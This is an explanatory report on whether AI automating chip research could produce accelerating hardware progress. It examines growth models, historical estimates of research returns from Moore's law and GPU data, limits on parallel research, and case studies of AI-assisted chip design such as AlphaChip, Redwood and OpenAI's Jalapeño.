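An explosion can also happen while humans still do some of the work. Moravec considered a version in which people keep working at a steady pace while computers contribute more and more. Progress looks ordinary for a long time because the computers' share is so small, but V still reaches infinity. But this version assumes that computers can do everything people do. Tasks that AI cannot do cap output in Tadepalli's model, and leaving them out is probably the most serious simplification for chip research.

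The assumption that λ and β never change is certainly false, since no chip can improve forever. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg (2009) argues that a growth model shouldn't be rejected just because it predicts infinite knowledge at a finite date, as some economists have held. Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity also produce infinities and still work well elsewhere. Sandberg recommends judging a growth model mainly by how well it fits ordinary past and present growth.

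The growth equation for chips doesn't predict when the acceleration will end, and models of human population had the same weakness. By Forethought's rough figures, population took 1,100 years to grow from 200 million to 400 million, and the next four doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. Researchers fitted curves to this history that reached infinity at a definite date. The acceleration was real and lasted for centuries, but Sandberg notes that population has departed from those curves since about 1970.

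### The recursive reproduction number

Epidemiologists describe an outbreak by its reproduction number, the average number of people each patient infects. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a similar number for AI research:

**R = χ · a / σ**

Here, a is how strongly an improvement in AI raises the productivity of later AI research. χ (chi) is the fraction of that gain that survives testing, integration and deployment, and σ (sigma) is how quickly further progress gets harder. Improvements amplify each other when R is above 1 and die away when it is below 1.

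Burtsev's model covers AI capability in general, but the chip equation fits into it if capability is the logarithm of H. A small percentage improvement in chips then raises research productivity by λ times that percentage because the workforce grows, and lowers it by β times that percentage because the next improvement is harder. So a equals λ and σ equals β. If χ is 1, R equals r. If only half of the gain survived, R would be half of r, so a loop with r = 1.5 would have an R of 0.75 and would fail.

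In this model, a lead in chip quality can produce a further lead. If two worlds are identical except that one starts with chips that are 10% better, then with λ = 1 and β = 0, so that r is infinite, the lead grows to 57% after three years. With β = 1 it stays at 10% forever, and with β = 2 it shrinks to 4% after three years.

Comparing this process to other chain reactions can mislead. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, uses the example of a nuclear reactor, where growth depends on how many new neutrons each neutron leads to. If that number stays slightly above 1, the number of neutrons grows exponentially, and each doubling takes the same time. In the chip equation, growth is exponential when r = 1, and when r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last.

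Delays can slow a chain reaction, as they did in the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led to 1.0006 others, and the reaction doubled every two minutes because some of the neutrons emerged after a delay. If none had been delayed, the same ratio would have doubled the reaction every tenth of a second. Burtsev finds something similar for AI research. If an improvement takes a fixed time to increase research productivity, a small lead can grow at most R-fold in that time. So even with a high r in chip research, the explosion could be slow if it takes years to get from a new design to a larger AI population.

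Fast progress also doesn't show that R is above 1. In the chip equation, multiplying δ by ten makes every doubling ten times as fast, but the ratio of each doubling time to the one before stays the same. A government that spent heavily on chip research could therefore produce a decade of very fast progress without changing R. R could also pass 1 without any visible jump in progress. Determining whether R is above 1 would require measuring how much each improvement adds to research productivity and how much harder it makes the next one.

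R can also change over time. In Burtsev's simulations, progress gets harder as AI approaches a fixed limit, so any period with R above 1 eventually ends. In one scenario R never rises above 1, but the feedback still shortens the time to reach an advanced level of AI from 96 years to 74. Burtsev chose these numbers for illustration, but the chip equation also shows feedback saving time when r is below 1. With λ = 1 and β = 2, r is 0.5 and growth never accelerates. AI researchers whose numbers grew with the chips would still make chips eight times better in 14 years, compared with 63 years for a fixed workforce that started at the same pace.

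## How much chip progress past research has bought

Chips are one of the few technologies for which researchers can estimate r, the returns to research, from decades of data. Chip companies have published their research budgets since the early 1970s, and improvements in their products are easy to measure.

In the best-known analysis, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) asked whether a fixed number of researchers can keep improving something by the same percentage every year. They looked at chips, crop yields, medical treatments and the US economy as a whole. In most of these cases, they measured research productivity by dividing the growth rate by the number of researchers. This measure falls if ideas are getting harder to find.

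For chips, they took the growth rate from Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a processor doubles about every two years. They assumed this pace was constant from 1971 to 2014. Any slowdown towards the end would only have strengthened their conclusion.

To estimate the number of researchers, Bloom and colleagues started with the research and development (R&D) spending of 30 chip companies and 11 makers of chip manufacturing equipment. Some of these companies, such as IBM and Samsung, do a lot of other research, so the team used the share of a company's patents that concerned semiconductors to decide how much of its budget to include. They then divided the total by the average income of American men with a college degree, which gives the number of such graduates the money could have hired, although some of it paid for equipment and materials. Dividing by wages also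 means that a less talented researcher, who presumably earns less, counts as less than one researcher.

By this measure, research effort in 2014 was 18 times as high as in 1971. The pace of improvement did not change, so research productivity fell by the same factor, or 6.8% per year. Bloom and colleagues kept the 18-fold figure in the version that the *American Economic Review* published in 2020.

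### A steep fall in productivity and a high r

Research productivity halved every 10 years in chips and every 13 years in the US economy as a whole, which seems to count against the chip technology loop. But Carl Shulman used the same study as evidence *for* an intelligence explosion.

Shulman told Patel that computing had become a million times better over the period, while the labour needed to improve it had risen 18-fold. A million-fold gain is about 20 doublings, and an 18-fold rise is about 4.2, so:

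**r = 20 ÷ 4.2 ≈ 4.8**

Each doubling of research effort came with almost five doublings of computing power. If people had used the million-fold gain in computing power to run AI researchers, the research workforce could have grown a million-fold, though it needed to grow only 18-fold to produce that gain. Shulman called the extra labour requirement trivial by comparison.

Research productivity in chips fell quickly per year because chips improved so quickly, but it fell slowly per doubling. Each doubling took about 15.5% more effort than the one before, so after 20 doublings, the effort needed for each one had grown about 18-fold. Bloom and colleagues also calculated a difficulty exponent, β, which removes the effect of speed. It was 0.2 for Moore's law, 3.4 for the US economy and between 4.5 and 7.2 for corn yields. They suggest that research productivity in chips may have fallen so fast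 because the industry expanded its research so much that it used up the easier ideas sooner.

Shulman made a small error in describing the million-fold gain as operations per second per dollar, because the study counted transistors. Doubling every two years for 43 years is 21.5 doublings, or a factor of 3 million, which gives an r of 5.2.

A bigger uncertainty is whose research to count. Bloom and colleagues tried several answers. In the table below, r is the doubling time of research effort divided by the doubling time of transistor counts, which was two years.

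| Research counted | Rise in effort, 1971–2014 | Effort doubled every | r |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main estimate | 18-fold | 10.3 years | 5.2 |
| Every firm's budget scaled by its share of semiconductor patents | 8-fold | 14.5 years | 7.2 |
| Full budgets of chip firms, with less weight on conglomerates and memory makers | 26-fold | 9.1 years | 4.6 |
| Intel only | 347-fold | 5.1 years | 2.5 |

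The Intel figure is too pessimistic because much of the 347-fold rise came from Intel growing faster than the rest of its industry. In 1971, Intel accounted for 0.4% of the industry's research spending. Even this pessimistic figure is well above 1.

Missing data from the early years would make r look too low. If the study overlooked companies that were active in 1971 but later disappeared, total effort rose less than 18-fold. Bloom and colleagues took care to include firms that few people now remember, such as Fairchild and National Semiconductor.

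### Compute per dollar instead of transistors

The chip technology loop depends on compute per dollar, which transistor counts track only roughly. Tom Davidson, one of the Forethought researchers, repeated the exercise with compute per dollar in the *Takeoff speeds report*. He used spending data from Bloom and colleagues, but adjusted them for inflation rather than wages and extended them beyond 2015. He also compared progress with *cumulative* research, as the definition of r requires.

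| Period | Compute per dollar doubled every | Cumulative research doubled every | r |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1970–2008 | 1.1 years | 8.2 years | 7.1 |
| 2008–2018 | 3.0 years | 12.8 years | 4.3 |
| 1970–2018 | 1.3 years | 8.8 years | 6.7 |
| 2006–2022, graphics processors (GPUs) only | 2.5 years | 12.8 years | 5.2 |

The value of r depends a lot on the choice of output measure. If Davidson had used transistor counts that doubled every two years, r for 1970–2018 would have been 4.4 instead of 6.7.

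Compute per dollar improved much more slowly after 2008, partly because r fell and partly because research spending grew more slowly. If r had stayed at 7.1, the slower growth in research would still have lengthened the doubling time from 1.1 to 1.8 years. The fall in r accounts for the rest of the increase, to 3.0 years. Shulman made the same observation to Patel, saying that the ratio is probably a bit lower now, but not by as much as the end of Moore's law might suggest.

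Davidson took the GPU figure of 5.2 as his best estimate of the current r. GPUs are the most relevant chips for AI, but this calculation compares progress in one kind of chip with research on all kinds. Davidson also reports that NVIDIA's own R&D grew by about 14% per year from 2005 to 2021, doubling roughly every five years. Dividing five years by the 2.5 years that GPUs took to double gives an r of only 2.0. This is probably too low for the same reason as the Intel figure, since NVIDIA also benefited from research at TSMC, whose budget grew by only 4–5% per year. A reasonable range for the historical r on AI chips is therefore about 2 to 5, and the higher end fits better if progress depended on the whole industry.

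A 2026 growth model by Davidson and co-authors has the number of chip researchers growing by 7.4% per year, close to the 6.8% that Bloom and colleagues found, but the match should not count as confirmation. The model assumes that r is 5 and that hardware improves by 37% per year, then divides 37 by 5 to get 7.4%. The two figures had to be close because r = 5 came from the spending data of Bloom and colleagues.

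### Forethought's adjustments

Historical r describes people using laboratories, test wafers and computers. Forethought tried to convert it into an r for AI researchers in four steps:

1. **Start at about 5.** This is Davidson's GPU estimate, and it covers all research inputs.
2. **Reduce it to 3.** AI would multiply only the thinking. Forethought assumes that thinking makes up 60% of the inputs to chip research, so a doubling of thinkers counts as 0.6 of a doubling of research, and 0.6 × 5 = 3.
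3. **Raise it to 6.** Better chips also let a company train a more capable model, and Forethought assumes that this doubles the benefit.
4. **Reduce it to 4.** Returns fall over time as researchers use up the easier improvements.

Forethought would lower the figure again because many experts think current chip technology is nearing fundamental limits. It doesn't say by how much, but it still expects r to be comfortably above 1.

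The third step is reasonable for a forecast of AI progress, but it goes beyond the loop as defined here, which counts instances of a fixed model. Without that step, the other two adjustments reduce r from 5 to 2. The loop would still accelerate, but with much less margin for error.

The 60% in the second step is an assumption, and it works best for small changes. It implies that a thousand times as many thinkers would do 63 times as much research in total, even with no more test wafers or microscopes, which seems too generous.

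Forethought calls its analysis a rough research note. It gives about a 65% chance that the chip technology loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself, leaving aside human obstacles such as regulation. Anyone confident that r is 4 would give a much higher probability, so the 65% seems to reflect serious doubt about that value of r.

### Progress that chip researchers did not produce

All of these estimates credit the measured research with the whole improvement in chips. Some of the credit belongs elsewhere.

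Larger factories and longer production runs can make chips cheaper without any new discoveries. Davidson puts the semiconductor industry's capital spending at around $130 billion per year, compared with about $70 billion for R&D. Savings from scale are more of a problem for estimates based on compute per dollar than for those based on transistor counts, and may partly explain why the compute-per-dollar estimates are higher.

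The main estimate includes research by 11 equipment makers but leaves out research by other suppliers, such as companies that sell design software.

**Other sciences.** A discovery in materials science can improve chips without appearing in any chip company's budget. Bloom and colleagues correctly said that this doesn't threaten their conclusion, because outside help makes chip researchers look more productive, and without it the measured fall in their productivity would have been steeper. But the same bias inflates r, and AI workers assigned to chip research would not automatically speed up the rest of science.

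Research budgets also buy computers, which improved enormously over the period. Dividing the budgets by wages hides this improvement, because computers that cost one graduate's salary count as about one graduate's worth of research effort, whether they were bought in 1971 or for $100,000 in 2014. Some of the measured progress therefore came from the older loop in which faster chips give designers better tools.

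Nobody has measured the combined contribution of these sources. If they produced a quarter of the improvement, r would fall from 5.2 to 3.9. To bring r down to 1, they would have to account for about 80% of the improvement, which seems unlikely. However, if r starts at 2, its value after Forethought's downward adjustments, they would only have to account for half.

Davidson notes that how much research to count also depends on the time horizon. Adapting existing manufacturing processes to AI may need only the specialists who design AI chips. Inventing a new kind of computing would draw on a much larger field, including materials science and the rest of electronics. He roughly estimates that research on computing and electronics as a whole costs about $400 billion per year, about five times as much as semiconductor research.

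### AI chips since 2023

More recent data show no sign that progress has stalled. Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 49% more performance each year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 36–66%. At that rate, performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years, compared with 2.5 years in Davidson's GPU data.

Performance per dollar grew by only 6% per year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to NVIDIA's Blackwell generation. Blackwell chips rose from about 6% of the spending in Epoch AI's data for 2024 to about two thirds in 2025. The 49% figure therefore largely reflects the switch to Blackwell.

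A longer comparison makes the 1.7-year doubling time more believable. NVIDIA's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, has about 200 times the performance of its P100 from 2016 and costs about 5.5 times as much after inflation. That makes it 37 times more cost-effective, or 5.2 doublings in nine years, which is one every 1.7 years. Performance alone would give 7.6 doublings. Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, also leaves out price, so that trend doesn't measure hardware quality in the sense used here. Rahman attributes the growth to better manufacturing and designs specialised for AI, with further gains from new number formats.

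The 49% may be too low in one respect, because Epoch AI's measure leaves out some of the benefit of smaller number formats. It multiplies the number of operations by the number of bits in each, so a chip that handles 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit numbers gets no extra credit. If a model works equally well with 8-bit numbers, that chip can run up to twice as many instances of it.

In other respects it could be too high. Epoch AI uses peak speeds from specification sheets, which real workloads rarely reach. The mix of chips also changed for reasons unrelated to research. In 2024, about a tenth of the spending went to the H20, a weakened chip that NVIDIA designed to comply with US export controls on China, and by the end of 2025 those sales had disappeared. Chips bought in 2025 gave 91% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2024, or about 82% more if the H20 is left out. Google's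 and Amazon's chips look cheap beside NVIDIA's because Epoch AI prices them at what the companies pay to have them made, whereas NVIDIA's prices include a large profit.

To get r from the recent trend, we would need to know how fast research effort grew over the same years. IC Insights' *Semiconductor R&D Spending to Rise 9% After Hitting Record in 2021* (2022) gives the nearest figures: chip companies spent $71.4 billion on R&D in 2021 and were forecast to spend $108.6 billion in 2026. That would be growth of almost 9% per year before adjusting for inflation, or a doubling about every eight years, which implies an r of about 5. This check is rough because it uses an old forecast that covers every kind of chip. If research on AI chips grew as fast as NVIDIA's budget did between 2005 and 2021, r would be about 3.

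Epoch AI's series ends in December 2025 because its sales data for 2026 are incomplete. The rise in rental prices in early 2026 reflects strong demand and is weak evidence about research productivity.

### What a thousandfold increase in researchers would do

From 1971 to 2014, research effort doubled a little over four times. At that rate, the industry would need about a century to increase it a thousandfold, which takes ten doublings. A large AI workforce could provide the same increase in months.

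Taken literally, the historical equation gives absurd results. If research effort has grown by 6.8% per year for a long time, all past research adds up to about 15 years of work at the current level. A workforce a thousand times as large would do that much work in five days, doubling the total. With an r of 5, that doubling would make chips 32 times better in less time than any factory needs to make a single test chip.

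The mistake is to assume that λ, the parallel-work exponent, is 1. Under steady growth, the data determine only r, which is λ divided by β. A λ of 1 with a β of 0.2 fits the history of chips exactly as well as a λ of 0.5 with a β of 0.1. Both give an r of 5, but they disagree about what would happen if the workforce suddenly became a thousand times larger:

| λ | Progress speeds up by a factor of | A doubling that would have taken two years takes |
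| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,000 | 18 hours |
| 0.75 | 178 | 4 days |
| 0.5 | 32 | 23 days |
| 0.25 | 5.6 | 4 months |

Later doublings would also speed up less. With a λ of 0.5, each takes 76% as long as the one before, instead of 57%.

Bloom and colleagues assumed a λ of 1 but said it could be lower in the short run. If the industry tried to double its research in a single year, it would probably run short of talented people and duplicate a lot of work. Over ten years, it would have time to adjust. Their data describe gradual growth, so an estimate of λ for a sudden jump would need another source.

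Research has grown quickly in a few fields, but none of these precedents is close to a thousandfold jump in chip research. In Davidson's examples, US space research grew about 75-fold from a small base between 1954 and 1966. The number of papers on Covid-19 rose almost a hundredfold in the first half of 2020. Davidson took this as evidence that scientists can change fields quickly, but doubted that the newcomers contributed nearly as much as the existing experts.

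The economist Phil Trammell thinks lowering λ isn't enough, because any fixed λ above zero still implies that a large enough workforce can make progress arbitrarily fast. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell 2026) gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers would double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find an improvement, install it, test it and then repeat the process several times.

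Trammell therefore adds a second requirement, which he calls parallelisation technology. This includes anything that helps people or AIs divide up research, work on the parts at the same time and put the results together. An accurate simulator of a production line is one example, because engineers can then test many changes at once. Effective research is limited by whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology for using them together. Three outcomes are then possible after AI takes over the research:

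- If parallelisation technology improves at least as fast as the research workforce grows, the usual equation still applies.
- If it improves more slowly than that, but faster than the technology the researchers are working on, there is still an explosion, but a slower one.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, AI may raise the growth rate once, without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

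Trammell believes that a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter limit. If so, the history of chips would show a high r no matter which of the three outcomes is ahead. An r below 1 would still be strong evidence against an explosion in this model, but an r of 5 does not guarantee one, because it comes from a period when the industry had ten years to absorb each doubling of its researchers.

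AI researchers might be easier to coordinate than people because they can start with identical knowledge and share code and experimental records without years of training. Trammell therefore thinks switching from people to AI could greatly raise the number of researchers who can usefully work at once. But he expects this to be a single jump, after which raising the number further would again take research. Identical AIs also tend to make the same mistakes, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to develop quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

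Trammell's article is mainly about AI software, where an experiment can be as simple as a training run. The limit may well be tighter for chips, since many chip experiments need a physical wafer.

He proposes measuring the limit directly by giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same research problem and a fixed amount of time. For software, the problem could be to train a small language model more efficiently. Researchers could see how large a group gets before its agents begin to duplicate each other's work, and how much that size increases with better coordination tools. The same experiment with a chip design problem would provide evidence on λ that is missing from the fifty-year record of Moore's law.

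## What AI systems do in chip research today

The past fifty years of chip progress came from human researchers. AI now does some of their work, and its share varies widely between stages of research.

Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ricursive Intelligence* estimates that designing a 3-nanometre chip takes 18–36 months and costs $600–650 million, of which 50–70% is human labour. Sequoia invests in AI chip design, so it has a reason to stress these costs, but they explain why so many companies want to automate the work. The table shows roughly how AI and people divided the work in late 2026.

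| Stage | The work | What AI does | What people still do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Architecture | Choosing the computing units, memory and connections | Compares options within a brief | Set the goals and usually the main design |
| Logic design | Writing code that describes the circuits | Writes whole prototypes and improves circuits in commercial chips | Write specifications and review results |
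| Verification | Finding errors before manufacture | Writes and runs tests, traces faults | Decide what counts as correct |
| Physical layout | Placing and wiring the circuits | Places large blocks, operates layout software | Approve the final layout |
| Manufacturing process | Developing the steps that form transistors and wires | Suggests machine settings | Choose materials, equipment and most experiments |
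| Lithography | Printing patterns on wafers | Speeds up calculations for the printing masks | Develop the machines |
| Packaging | Joining processors and memory | Searches for workable arrangements | Develop the materials and methods |

AI's work on logic design and layout has gone into finished commercial chips. The public evidence for the last three rows is much thinner.

### Architecture

*Design Conductor*, a March 2026 paper by Krishna, Krishna and Chin of the startup Verkor, describes an AI agent that designed a simple processor in 12 hours. The agent took several versions to a finished layout before choosing one, which would be a slow way for people to compare options.

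However, the agent was weak at processor architecture. When one version missed its target speed, the agent began a major restructuring instead of looking for a simpler cause. The results also depended on how carefully people worded the request. The 219-word specification capped the average number of clock cycles per instruction, and without that limit the agent sometimes produced a processor that handled certain operations significantly worse. Krishna and colleagues concluded that experienced human architects would remain critical.

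*Design Conductor 2.0* (2026), from the same team, reports that a new version made better choices two months later. It designed an encryption circuit for both a 7-nanometre process and an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. The system used a very different design for each because they suit different arrangements of logic. In the team's largest project, people still chose the algorithm, the device and the clock speed. They also told the system to ignore error handling, which a commercial product would probably need.

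The division of labour was similar in *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026). A person set the goals, proposed the main architectural directions, approved the work and decided when to stop. AI agents did the detailed design and testing, which included 115 simulations, 40 FPGA implementations and four runs on a physical board.

### Logic design

Logic designers write register-transfer level (RTL) code, which describes what a chip's circuits do in each clock cycle. It looks much like software, and language models can now write a lot of it.

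Verkor's first processor reached 1.48 GHz against a target of 1.6 GHz, and its benchmark score roughly matched a 2011 Intel Celeron's. These figures come from design software and a research model of a 7-nanometre process that no factory runs. Some people in the industry objected that the language models might have been trained on similar open-source processors.

That objection is weaker for the system's later work. In March 2026, Google published TurboQuant, a method for compressing the data that a language model keeps in memory while it runs. Krishna and colleagues knew of no hardware for it when they asked Design Conductor 2.0 to build some. In 80 hours, the system produced a design with 5,129 arithmetic units and fitted it to an FPGA.

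The startup Architect Labs went further in August 2026 with Redwood, an accelerator for running AI models in robots and drones. Two human architects wrote a specification, and the company says its AI system then generated all the RTL code, tests and supporting software in under two weeks. A small version of Redwood runs on an AMD FPGA at 250 MHz. According to a translation of the Redwood paper in 凤凰网's *一颗完全由AI设计的芯片，全球首款* (2026), the design was running a small Qwen language model by the third week.

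Architect Labs also projected that Redwood, if made on a Samsung 8-nanometre process, would be 1.75 times as fast as NVIDIA's Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for similar uses, and would use 1.9 times less power. Buntz (2026), in *Startup Architect Labs says its AI-designed chip beats NVIDIA's Jetson Orin Nano*, points out that this compares a projection with a measured product. Peddie, in *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon*, likewise calls the project a prototype and a projection. Architect Labs calibrated its estimate with measurements from the FPGA, which is better than using simulation alone, but a manufactured chip could still run slower or hotter. A specialised chip should also beat a more general one at its chosen task, whoever designed it.

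A Qwen model running on the prototype Redwood accelerator suggested improvements to the accelerator itself. This resembles a small version of the chip technology loop, but the suggestions came from one small model and did not depend on better chips having enlarged the AI population.

Large companies have used AI more narrowly, on circuits for real products. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses language models to propose changes to code and automated tests to select the best ones. VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code* reported that AlphaEvolve found unnecessary bits in an arithmetic circuit for Google's AI chips, the Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). According to the 2025 technical paper that introduced AlphaEvolve, however, the ordinary software that turns RTL code into circuits had independently found the same saving. AlphaEvolve therefore improved the code,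 but that change probably did little for the finished chip.

Google later made stronger claims. By May 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) described AlphaEvolve as a regular tool for optimising the next generation of TPUs. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, said that its counterintuitive proposal for one circuit was so efficient that Google had put it directly into the new silicon, but he gave no figure for the benefit. Scientific American's *New Google AI Chatbot Tackles Complex Math and Science* attributes AlphaEvolve's best-known figure, a saving of 0.7% of Google's computing resources, to more efficient use of existing capacity, so the saving did not come from better chips.

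OpenAI has published figures on how AI helped design Jalapeño, its first chip, which it developed with Broadcom to run AI models. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) reports the company's claim that AI assistance made the chip's matrix units 10% smaller and its vector units 8% smaller. OpenAI also told the Hot Chips conference that AI had beaten a human baseline by 56% on one multiplication circuit, according to ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). These improvements over human work are small parts of a large project, but engineers have manufactured and tested the chip that contains them.

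### Verification

Krishna and colleagues write that verification is often estimated to take more than half of all spending on a chip design. Unlike a software company, a chip company may have to make new masks, the templates for printing circuits, to fix a mistake after release. One set for a 2-nanometre chip costs more than $30 million.

Chip design work divides easily among AI instances. According to Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months*, Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, said the company's engineers run hundreds of agents on verification, circuit timing and chip area. He added that this is much less straightforward than having an agent write and test ordinary software.

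Researchers are starting to publish controlled comparisons. *VeriSegue* (2026) combines a locally trained system with a large language model to generate tests for processors and AI accelerators. It reached full functional coverage in all five one-hour runs on CVA6, an open-source processor absent from its training, while FLAME, a rival AI method, did so in two of five. Functional coverage is the share of planned situations that the tests have exercised, so full coverage does not rule out mistakes in situations nobody planned for.

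Architect Labs reports coverage above 95% for every block of Redwood and no bugs in the first version it moved from simulation to the FPGA. Verkor is more open about the gaps in its tests. For the TurboQuant design, a shortage of simulation servers limited the full test to a context of 64 tokens, about a paragraph of text. Krishna and colleagues suggest that more servers would allow tests with 32,000 tokens, much closer to real use.

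*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how one person, directing AI agents on evenings and weekends, built a system with a stated level of verification for every layer. The verification included computer-checked proof, which can cover cases that tests miss. The project went from empty code repositories to tape-out, the point at which a design goes to the factory, in five weeks. It used a community shuttle, a service that puts many people's designs on shared wafers. That is fast for one person, but tape-out does not show that the manufactured chip works.

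It is not clear that AI has made whole chip projects more successful. The Redwood paper, as translated by 凤凰网, contrasts industry claims of up to tenfold productivity gains with project results. Only 14% of projects got a working chip from their first manufacturing attempt, the lowest share in nearly twenty years, and 75% were behind schedule. Most of these projects probably started before current agents existed, so the figures are weak evidence about what those agents can do. They do suggest that the AI tools of a few years ago sped up individual tasks without solving the problems that delay a complete chip.

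### Physical layout and the AlphaChip dispute

Layout begins with a floorplan, which fixes the positions of a chip's large blocks, many of them memory. Engineers want connected blocks close together, because long wires slow signals and use more power, but they have to leave enough room for the wiring.

Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google began applying AI to this problem in 2018. In Sequoia Capital's *How Ricursive Intelligence's Founders are Using AI to Shape The Future*, Mirhoseini recalls that they knew little about chip design at the time and worked closely with the TPU team. Their system, later named AlphaChip, places one block at a time. Each finished arrangement is scored on estimated wire length and crowding, and over many attempts the system learns which placements score well. Training on earlier designs helps it with new ones. In a 2021 paper in *Nature*, the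 team reported that the method produced floorplans in under six hours that matched or beat human ones on power, performance and area.

Google then used AlphaChip in several generations of TPU. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* reports that AlphaChip laid out more of the floorplan in each new generation up to Trillium, the sixth, and that its placements had shorter wires on average than the TPU team's.

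Other researchers doubted that the method was better than existing software. A group led by Andrew Kahng at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt it and published *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* in 2023. Commercial software and simulated annealing, a decades-old search technique, generally did as well or better on the group's test designs. Igor Markov, a chip design researcher at Synopsys, argued in *Communications of the ACM* in 2024 that the *Nature* paper had omitted important details and used weak comparisons.

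Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that the San Diego group had not first trained the method on earlier designs, had used far less computing power, had stopped training too soon and had tested the method on older chip technologies. By then, *Nature* had reviewed the original paper again and let it stand with an addendum.

The reply gives good reason not to treat the San Diego result as a test of the system Google used. It does not show whether that system beats the best commercial software, because outsiders cannot run the comparison on Google's confidential TPU designs. AlphaChip's repeated use in TPUs is better evidence of its value to Google than either side's benchmarks are. But wire length is only one influence on a chip's cost and speed, and Google compared AlphaChip with its own engineers.

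Goldie and Mirhoseini have since founded Ricursive Intelligence, which raised $300 million at a $4 billion valuation in January 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ricursive Intelligence nabs $300M to speed up chip design with AI* (2026). The company's most concrete published result is in software. Its *Introducing Ripple-65B Preview, a Frontier Open-Weight Model* reports that a model developed for $32 million scored 80.52 on TerminalBench 2.1, a test of coding agents. An internal variant of the model powers the company's chip design platform, but the announcement includes no chip layout or comparison with other design tools.

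Coding ability is relevant to chip design, but applying software habits to hardware can cause mistakes. Krishna and colleagues found that language models sometimes treated RTL code as if it ran one line at a time, like software. In one case, their agent predicted that removing dependent lines of code would shorten the slowest path through the circuit, and it identified the mistake only after reading the timing reports. Ricursive has yet to show what its platform can do, but its founders' record with AlphaChip is a better reason to take the company seriously than Ripple's score.

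The established design software companies Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens also sell AI agents for chip design. In *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026*, Downing (2026) notes that the companies define "autonomous" differently and that older tools still check the work of all the agents. Synopsys's Autopilot combines seven specialised agents, and the company planned to make it generally available by the end of 2026 (Downing's *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*).

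### Manufacturing, lithography and packaging

None of these projects automated the research that TSMC and ASML do. Chip factories have long used machine learning to spot defects and adjust equipment, but keeping an existing process running well is easier than developing a new one.

Some of the best public evidence on process development comes from *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development*, a 2023 *Nature* paper by Keren Kanarik and colleagues at Lam Research, which makes chip factory equipment. Engineers and algorithms searched for machine settings that would produce a hole of the right shape in a simulation of plasma etching, a step that carves tiny holes into a wafer. Each trial had a cost, as a real test wafer would, and the aim was to reach the target at the lowest total cost.

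The engineers did better than the algorithms at the start, when the results were far from the target, but worse at the final adjustments. Algorithms working alone usually failed to beat the best engineer. When an expert began the search and an algorithm finished it, the search cost about half as much as when the expert worked alone.

Those algorithms were statistical optimisers with little knowledge of chemistry or physics. A language model from 2026 would know much more and might be able to take over part of the expert's role. But the experiment only covered tuning a single step, after people had chosen the materials and the machine, and it took place in a simulation, where trials are quick and can't break anything.

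In lithography, AI has mainly helped with calculation. Light blurs at the scale of modern circuits, so engineers distort the pattern on a mask to get the right shape on the wafer. NVIDIA announced in 2024 that TSMC was putting cuLitho, NVIDIA's software for these calculations, into production, and said that a generative AI method had doubled the speed. This saves computing time and could make more elaborate masks practical, but people still design ASML's machines. In packaging, Synopsys sells software that uses AI to search for arrangements of stacked chips that limit heat and preserve signal quality. These arrangements still rely on bonding methods and materials that human researchers developed.

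Based on public evidence, AI is much further along at the work of NVIDIA's chip designers than at the work of TSMC's process engineers. Process research may be more automated than it appears, since chipmakers have good reasons to keep their methods secret.

### Compute per dollar and design time

Jalapeño is the best available case for studying whether AI improves chips or only speeds up their design, because working chips exist and OpenAI has described what AI contributed.

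The project was fast. OpenAI (2026) says it took nine months from initial design to tape-out, and ServeTheHome counts those nine months from the first RTL code. Shan and colleagues count about 16 months from the team's first hires. They accept that AI sped up the work, but also credit heavy spending, pragmatic design decisions and an excellent team. OpenAI could also draw on Broadcom's experience, and it claims only that its models accelerated parts of the process. Without a similar project that did not use AI, it is impossible to say how many months AI saved.

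OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that the chip does 1.5 to 1.9 times as much AI work per watt at peak throughput as NVIDIA's Blackwell systems. But hardware quality depends on work per dollar, and Shan and colleagues found that Jalapeño's output per dollar was almost the same as that of NVIDIA's newer Rubin generation. Part of Jalapeño's cost advantage came from paying Broadcom's profit margin instead of NVIDIA's higher one, which isn't a technical improvement. However, the Rubin results used speculative decoding, a software technique that makes each token several times cheaper, and the Jalapeño results did not, so Jalapeño may pull ahead if it uses the technique too. OpenAI supplied all the Jalapeño figures, although Shan and colleagues watched the benchmark run in OpenAI's laboratory.

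AI's measured contribution to the circuits was much smaller than these differences between chips. If the blocks that AI shrank by 8% and 10% filled the entire processor, and all of them shrank by 10%, the same area of silicon could hold about 11% more computing units. Compute per dollar has recently grown by 30–49% per year, so an 11% gain would equal three to five months of ordinary progress. The true gain must be smaller, because the processor contains other circuits and the customer also pays for memory and packaging.

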